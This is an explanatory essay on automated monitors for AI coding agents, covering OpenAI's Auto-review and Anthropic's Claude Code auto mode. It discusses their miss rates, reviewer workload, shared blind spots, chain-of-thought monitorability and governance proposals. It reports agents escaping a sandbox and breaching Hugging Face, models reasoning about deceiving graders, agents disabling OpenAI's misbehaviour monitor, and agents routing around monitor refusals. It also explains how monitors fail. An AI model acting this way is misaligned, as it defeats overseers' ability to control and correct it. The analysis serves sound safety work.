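According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex keeps the same file and network limits. The monitor replaces the person who grants exceptions to those limits.

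Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the monitor reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, users would have had to review all 720 requests.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is similar. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without a check, since people can review those edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that labels them safe or dangerous. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want those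 explanations to lead it to a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

### How many dangerous actions do monitors miss?

The developers have published these miss rates. "Overeager" actions are ones that go beyond what the user authorised.

| Monitor | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
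| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through instructions hidden in outside content | 0.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to ordinary use, because those actions came from real sessions. But it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

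BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a far worse result. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of the 142 never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. The gap between 17% and 81% is too large to be chance, so the miss rate must depend heavily on which tasks testers choose and what they count as dangerous.

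Auto mode still did much better than the paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

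Neither company claims that its monitor is reliable enough to use alone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Watching a whole run

A series of actions can do harm even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company then added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it while the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity.

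By October, OpenAI had a larger system for its own research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides it into four automated layers and a human response, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers work. Classifiers that need little compute check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, and a reviewer model reads the recent reasoning and actions in the cases they flag. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers didn't flag, to help find what they miss.

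The most capable models in training skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn or when the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That is frequent enough to catch an attack that develops over days, but a nine-second deletion would be over before the next check. To prevent such a deletion, a monitor has to hold the action until it has decided whether to allow it, as Auto-review does.

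### Would a monitor have prevented the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team before its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI based this claim on a replay of the recorded activity with the new safeguards. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

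The claim is plausible. OpenAI already monitored agents' reasoning before the incident, but mainly in its staff's coding work and not in research tests like this one. If the monitor had covered those tests, it would have had a good chance of detecting 1,200 agents exchanging messages.

It is still a self-reported result from a company that knew what the monitor had to find. To judge it, outsiders would also need to know how many false alarms the same settings would have raised that month. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. People received the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued after the first and resumed two days after the second.

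An incident in September is better evidence, because the monitor was running. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, by contrast, more than five hours passed between the alert inside OpenAI and the first attempts to stop the runs. But even in the 18 minutes of the September case, an agent that acts every 4.5 seconds could take 240 actions.

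### Why people remain a bottleneck

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Then

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

People would need about 83 hours a day to check roughly 1,000 alerts at five minutes each, which is full-time work for 11 people. Each would handle 12 alerts an hour, about the most that alarm guides consider manageable over the long term.

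Almost all of this work would be on false alarms. If ten of the million actions are dangerous and the monitor catches nine, fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. Reviewers who have dismissed 99 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert too, like users who approve permission prompts by reflex.

The company can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more. Anthropic's figures for the two stages of its classifier show how steep this trade-off can be. The table applies them to the same million actions, assuming a person spends five minutes on each false alarm.

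| | Quick first stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False alarms a day | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours of checking a day | About 7,100 | About 330 |
| Missed per 1,000 dangerous actions | 66 | 170 |

The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Developers often accept this trade-off because people stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. OpenAI says it accepted that its automated code reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults because users bypass slow or noisy systems.

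Auto-review and auto mode reduce human work by returning most refusals to the agent. If three in every 10,000 actions stop for the user, as in OpenAI's snapshot, a million actions produce 300 interruptions. At five minutes each, these take 25 hours, spread across many users. But nobody looks at the other refusals unless the company samples them, and an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions may need attention even if the monitor blocks every one.

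### Who supervises the monitor?

If people can't keep up with the agent, they can't check every decision of a monitor that works at the same speed. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need checking too.

People can escape this regress because they can learn how often the monitor is wrong without judging every decision. They can plant dangerous actions, review random samples and replay past incidents, all at their own pace. If a monitor catches 300 out of 300 planted actions, its miss rate for actions of that kind is probably below 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. The result is only weak evidence of how well the monitor catches kinds of action that nobody thought to plant, and the company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the monitor.

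The monitor also has to keep running. Rao (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's own agents had disabled the company's internal system for monitoring misbehavior. Operators therefore need to keep the monitor beyond the agent's reach and halt the run by default if the monitor stops reporting.

### Do monitors and agents share blind spots?

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases:

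share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if the second misses half of the actions the first misses, together they miss 5%.

Agents and their monitors may well make related mistakes, because developers often build both from similar models. When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, the classifier monitoring the agent was a Claude model. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. An agent makes much the same mistake when it treats a vague request as permission.

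People don't necessarily catch what an automated monitor misses. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of these (5%), compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had nothing at stake, so more careful reviewers might have caught more.

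Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor different information from the agent. When Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record gives the agent's own view of events less influence over the decision. A company could also use another developer's model as the monitor, or add simple rules that don't depend on a model's judgement.

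### Will agents' reasoning stay readable?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The text may show what an agent intends before it does anything wrong.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) gives two possible reasons. Better basic training lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some later training gives them more control over what they write. The paper calls these two measures imperfect but concludes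 that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face replay had been highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the test's graders, so the same monitor might not raise the alarm as early with a model that writes down less of its reasoning. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning, but it also can't use that reasoning as an early warning. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

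### Proposals for enforcing rules at machine speed

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes extending automatic checks from single products to whole organisations. Its proposed system, AGIL, would sit between a company's AI systems and its data. It would take less than 100 milliseconds to decide whether to permit, modify or deny each requested action, or refer it to a person.

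A decision made in 100 milliseconds would add only about 2% to a 4.5-second action, but making the right decision in that time is difficult. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not tested whether AGIL can do it, and they state that no prototype or performance data exist. They compared the design on paper with three types of past incident and estimated, for example, that it would have caught a misbehaving agent at Meta in under a second. This is evidence that the design has a component meant for such a case, but not that the component would work. They also acknowledge the regress problem, and would have people set the policies, thresholds and exceptions.

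*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses who is legally responsible for what an agent does. Its proposed scheme, AULA, would register each agent to an identified person or company and use software to check the agent's actions against contracts and laws as it worked. Registration could help a victim such as Hugging Face, which didn't know for four days whose agents had attacked it. But automatic checking is easy only when the legal rules are precise. Software can enforce a spending cap exactly, but it would have to interpret a duty to act reasonably, and it could then raise false alarms or miss violations like any other monitor. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

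The evidence for both schemes is therefore much weaker than for Auto-review and auto mode, which at least have published error rates. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi do suggest a sensible way to start collecting evidence. For about three months before enforcement starts, their system would only record what it would have blocked. A company could then compare those records with its staff's judgements before letting the software block anything.
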